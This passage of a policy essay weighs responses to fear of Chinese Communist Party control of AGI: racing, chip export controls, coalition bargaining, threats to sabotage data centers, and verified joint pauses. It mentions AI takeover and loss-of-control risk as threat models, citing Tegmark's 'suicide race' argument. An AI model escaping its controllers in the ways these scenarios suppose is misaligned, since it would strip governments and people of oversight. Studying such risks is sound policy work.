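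| A harsher party is more careless | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The stakes are higher if a harsher party is also more careful, because its AI would be most likely to work in the cases where the party would use it worst. So Shih's point, if right, weakens the carelessness premise but makes the control premise matter more.

### Has anyone estimated v?

There are hardly any published estimates of v. The closest thing to one is a comment in the LessWrong thread about the AI race, which attributes about two-fifths of the badness of a Chinese win to a greater risk of AI takeover and about three-fifths to a worse future without a takeover. The commenter adds that the two effects are hard to separate, because China is more likely to win a close race, and a close race is more dangerous whoever wins.

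The split doesn't determine v. If the risk is 10% for an American win and 30% for a Chinese one, the split implies a v of about 0.57 when the overlap counts as part of the takeover risk, and 0.75 when it counts as part of the worse future. If the Chinese risk is 20%, the range is roughly 0.81 to 0.86. All of these values except 0.57 are above both thresholds in the worked example, 0.47 and 0.60. So someone could think that CCP control causes most of the harm in a Chinese win and still have good reason not to race.

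Another commenter in the thread cares somewhat more about a lead that would give the United States time for safety work than about how the CCP would use superintelligence, but says this might reverse within six months. A third reports that the same people have named AI takeover as their main worry at some times and Chinese values at others. People this unsure of their reasons probably don't have a precise v in mind.

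Delaney gives no number either, but expects a CCP-led future to be fairly pleasant while missing most of the value that moral progress could bring. An American-led future might miss most of that value too, so v need not be near zero. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 and a merely pleasant one 10, and the chance of an excellent one is 20% under American leadership and 2% under Chinese leadership. The expected values are then 28 and 11.8, so v is about 0.42. If the American chance were 5%, v would be about 0.81.

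One person who replied to Delaney was torn and thought they might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite their family's history with the party. That would put v at 1 or a little above. They also thought both futures would be incredibly risky if AGI came soon.

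## If the fear is authoritarian control, is racing the right response?

Racing China to AGI involves both slowing China and speeding up American companies. If the fear is authoritarian control, slowing China makes much more sense. The goal is to keep the CCP from getting AGI, or at least from getting it first, and that goal gives others no reason to build AGI soon except to stay ahead of the CCP.

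This section assumes for now that AGI always does what its controllers intend, in order to isolate which policy the fear of authoritarian control supports by itself. The assumption favors racing, because it means racing can't cause a loss of control over AGI.

### Which policies help with which harms?

No single policy deals with everything that people fear from the party:

| Policy | Repression inside China | Permanent party rule in China | Coercion abroad and worldwide lock-in |
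|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed American development | No help, and could make it worse sooner | Little help | Helps if it lengthens the lead |
| Keeping chips from China | Helps against the most demanding surveillance | Delays it | Strong help |
| A coalition that bargains from strength | Helps if Beijing accepts limits | Helps if Beijing accepts limits | Strong help while the lead lasts |
| Threats to sabotage AGI projects | No help with existing AI | Helps if the threats work | Helps if the threats work |
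| A verified joint limit | No help with existing AI | Helps while it lasts | Helps while it lasts |

An American lead does little for people in China, because the Communist Party doesn't need the best AI to control them, only AI that is good enough. Faster American progress could even hurt them, because Chinese labs keep up partly by copying American models and would probably speed up too.

Suppose that at an ordinary pace the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China seven months later. If racing cut the American time to 24 months and China kept up by copying, the American lead would still be seven months, but the Chinese Communist Party would have AGI in 31 months instead of 43.

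Now suppose that the United States did not hurry but used chip controls to build a two-year lead, the most Anthropic thinks is possible. It would still reach AGI in 36 months, and China would take 60. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests spending six months on safety, which would leave the United States 18 months ahead. Even if AGI were certain to obey its controllers, those six months would be useful for building checks against an American president or company that tried to abuse it.

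A lead matters much more for coercion abroad, which depends on who is stronger. Taiwan would be safer if its defenders had better AI than an attacker, and countries that could buy good AI elsewhere would have less to fear if China threatened to cut them off. Worldwide lock-in also requires Beijing to dominate its rivals or outlast them. But to prevent domination, the United States and its allies may only have to keep up. They would need to be ahead if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive, because they would have no time to catch up.

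### Would keeping chips from China do more?

Selling China advanced chips would probably shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which it considers worth a lead of one to two years. It estimates that the safety laws under discussion in the United States would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

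The blog also cites projections from 2025 of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and other advantages scale logarithmically, then safety rules that cost 2% would set the United States back by less than a week. A fall from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would set it back by eight to 17 months. The gap between the two countries' models is only about seven months, so computing power isn't the only factor. But safety rules would have to cost far more than 2% to cause as large a setback as losing that much of the chip advantage.

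Some safety rules might lengthen America's lead. Astral Codex Ten points out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect their models from theft, and that chip-tracking technology would help catch smugglers. An American who opposes safety rules because of China but wants to sell it chips is probably not motivated mainly by fear of Chinese AGI. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing.

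It is less clear how much chip controls would reduce repression. Monitoring everything that people in China write or say near a device might take fewer than 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and no realistic controls would leave the police with fewer than that. Watching everyone on video would take far more. If one chip could follow 100 people at a time (an invented figure), the party would need 14 million chips, about 170 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger. Controls might prevent video surveillance on that scale for years.

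However, the police would probably be among the last to run short of chips, because the party can decide who gets them and could take them from hospitals and game companies first. Moderate controls might therefore hurt ordinary Chinese people considerably while hardly affecting surveillance. Anthropic does not estimate how much repression tighter controls would prevent.

The existing export controls also have gaps. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American export law does not prevent this because it covers chip sales but not remote use. The party would probably hesitate to send its police files abroad, so this loophole matters more for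 building models than for surveillance.

One objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programs years before the controls, and Astral Codex Ten argues that China would try to become self-sufficient even if it could buy everything it wanted. That seems right, although a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. The blog says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Controls can therefore delay the party's AGI but probably not prevent it.

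### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. Xi realizes his mistake, declares a national emergency and orders China to build its own within a year. Gwern suggests several things that the United States could do in the meantime:

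- Hack Chinese AI programs on a huge scale.
- Get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China.
- Share AGI with the party, or license it, to buy it off.
- Enjoy a year of 10% economic growth while China catches up.

Gwern complains that advocates don't say which of these they would choose, or why they expect a future government to go through with it. Asking the AGI for a plan would not help if the only plans that worked were ones the government had already refused to carry out. The United States was in a similar position after 1945. It had built the atomic bomb partly for fear that Germany would, though Germany turned out to have no serious rival project. The American success then made the Soviet Union want a bomb too. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, which in theory might have preserved the American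 monopoly, but no president was going to do it.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence. The United States would then have to either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

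Anthropic's answer is for the United States to keep renewing its lead. In the future it hopes for, China has no models comparable to the best American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and by then American companies have better ones. That could work for as long as American companies keep improving their models and the chip controls hold. But it is a plan for staying ahead indefinitely, with no account of how the contest could safely end.

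A winner with more modest aims could spend the year on defense. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser used its model Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A country with a year's lead could do the same for its allies' banks and power grids. Much of that protection would last after China caught up, because fixed bugs usually stay fixed. Gwern's question is therefore much harder for people who hope that victory would end one-party rule in China than for those who want time to protect everyone else.

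### Could democracies bargain from strength?

Amodei would use a lead to bargain. In a 2024 essay, he described a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. Eventually, even its worst enemies would be better off giving up the competition. He has since described the aim more mildly, as a stronger position in negotiating the "rules of the road" for powerful AI.

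The plan assumes that the allies stay together, that their lead lasts long enough to negotiate and that Beijing would rather accept a deal than fight. It appeals to people who fear authoritarian control mainly because its rules could limit repression inside China. But a limit on surveillance would weaken the Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing would resist it more than almost anything else. It would probably agree much more readily to rules against AI-designed bioweapons.

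Anthropic prefers to negotiate from a large lead because it thinks a lead brings influence. Nuclear history only partly supports this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But in 1987 they agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles after the United States had put new ones in Europe. A large lead gives the weaker side more reason to make concessions, but it gives the stronger side less reason to make its own, and the weaker side may prefer to wait until it has caught up.

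OpenAI would bring China in earlier. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from May, the company supports a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. China would have to accept American leadership but could join without first admitting defeat.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety researcher at MIT, calls Amodei's coalition plan a delusion. He argues that the plan virtually guarantees China will race too, and that both sides will cut corners. He writes that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so this is a "suicide race" that everyone loses if anyone finishes.

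Tegmark's objection depends on AGI not doing what its controllers intend. If he is right, neither government would control what it built, and it would hardly matter which was worse. If AGI turns out to be easy to control, his argument gives someone who fears the CCP little reason to stop racing. A reader of the essay similarly comments that the crux is whether loss of control is a bigger danger than near-permanent authoritarianism. The reader says that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–25%, but suspects that he puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it.

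Tegmark prefers "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals, such as discovering drugs. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards, and would hold back AGI until developers could give numerical guarantees that they could control it. He expects both the United States and China to do this out of self-interest, as they already do with medicines and aircraft.

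These standards would keep AGI from the Chinese Communist Party for as long as nobody could control it. But the party could keep improving tools that people can control, such as camera systems that recognize Uyghur faces. The standards would also permit AGI once it was safe, which is when someone who fears Chinese control would start to worry.

### Could threats of sabotage keep AGI out of Beijing's hands?

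*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes an American race for superintelligence, although Wang's company at the time, Scale AI, had urged Trump to win "the AI war". It proposes to prevent anyone from dominating the world with AI by threatening to wreck the attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

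A country that saw a rival trying for a monopoly on superintelligence would start with spying. It might then get insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage the training of the rival's model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they realize it. Hiding a project underground would not help much, because the data center would take three to five times as long to build and its owner would still have to fear hackers and disloyal staff.

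If the threats worked, they would stop the party from dominating the world without requiring the United States to build AGI first or trust a Chinese promise. But Beijing could make the same threats, so Washington would have to give up on winning the race. The threats would also do nothing about the AI that Chinese police already use.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but doubt it would last. As developers find more efficient methods, they will need fewer chips in one place, and rivals will have no large data center to attack. If companies get much better at keeping out hackers and spies, missile strikes will be the only option left. A government might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless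 activity. They think one might if the other side's AI was clearly in an intelligence explosion, but by then it could be too late.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the danger of attack as an argument against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China would then have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways, and each has a problem:

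- China might not realize what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would be very hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but only if the race was close, and then the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

Better security doesn't solve this, because if China can't keep up by stealing American work, it has more reason to attack. This is a strong objection to any plan for a long and obvious lead, but it depends on Beijing believing that superintelligence is near and decisive, and there is little sign yet that it does. An American lead is therefore probably safer now than it would be on the eve of superintelligence, which is when Aschenbrenner most wants one.

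### Could both sides agree to wait?

Under a verified joint limit, neither country would build AGI for the time being, and each would let the other check that it was complying. Governments would probably cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and track advanced chips to enforce the cap.

Katzke and Futerman argue that this would be easier than it looks, because racing is so dangerous that each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustrative game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, because its project could still end in war, loss of control or tyranny at home. A country that holds back alone gets 0. By these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so the checks could be far from perfect.

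The answer depends a lot on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a country would have to be at least 58% sure that the other side would hold back too. It would also need to be more sure if it thought racing alone would probably end well. A strong fear of Chinese control is therefore a reason to insist on thorough inspections, but it doesn't rule out an agreement.

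Aschenbrenner replies that any agreement would be too easy to break. If a few months' lead can be decisive, a country that secretly resumed work might win before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues are also skeptical of a voluntary halt. They point out that armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt. They expect each side to continue in secret unless someone can check on it and threaten force.

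How easily a country could cheat depends on how soon the other side would notice. If a country needed 12 months to get from the agreed limit to superintelligence and inspectors caught it after three, the other side would have nine months to protest, restart its own program or sabotage the cheater's program. If the country needed only two months, the inspectors would catch it too late. An agreement would therefore be safer if it stopped development well short of superintelligence.

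Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to spot, because it would need the very largest data centers. They draw on research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both. The same conditions suggest that a treaty against AI surveillance would be very hard to enforce, since a camera system that finds shoplifters can also find protesters.

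Satellites alone would not be enough. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Horinger data center was about four times their lowest, and satellite images can't show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. To find out, inspectors would have to enter the data centers or put monitoring devices on the chips, and both governments would worry about what else the inspectors might learn.

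The American advantage in chips would make an agreement less risky for the United States, because if China cheated, American companies could restart with far more computing power. Chip controls and a joint limit therefore work well together, but Beijing would probably demand an end to the controls as part of any deal, which would weaken this protection.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation essential, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated a good deal during the Cold War. Short of a complete halt, governments could agree on compulsory safety tests or work together to prevent misuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit there are few concrete ideas for enforcing such agreements beyond severe economic sanctions. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival were certain to race regardless. But they deny that any country is certain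 to race, and argue that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.

Some pressure for a joint limit now comes from inside the American companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They want Washington to back it because any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

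For someone who fears the CCP, the main risk of waiting is that China could use the time to catch up. If China needs about ten years to match American chip production, a pause of two or three years would preserve much of the American advantage, but a pause of ten might leave none. In the long run, more efficient methods would also let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware, which would make an agreement to pause almost impossible to enforce.

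Unlike racing, waiting also allows more time before AGI in which the party could change course, as it did after Mao's death.
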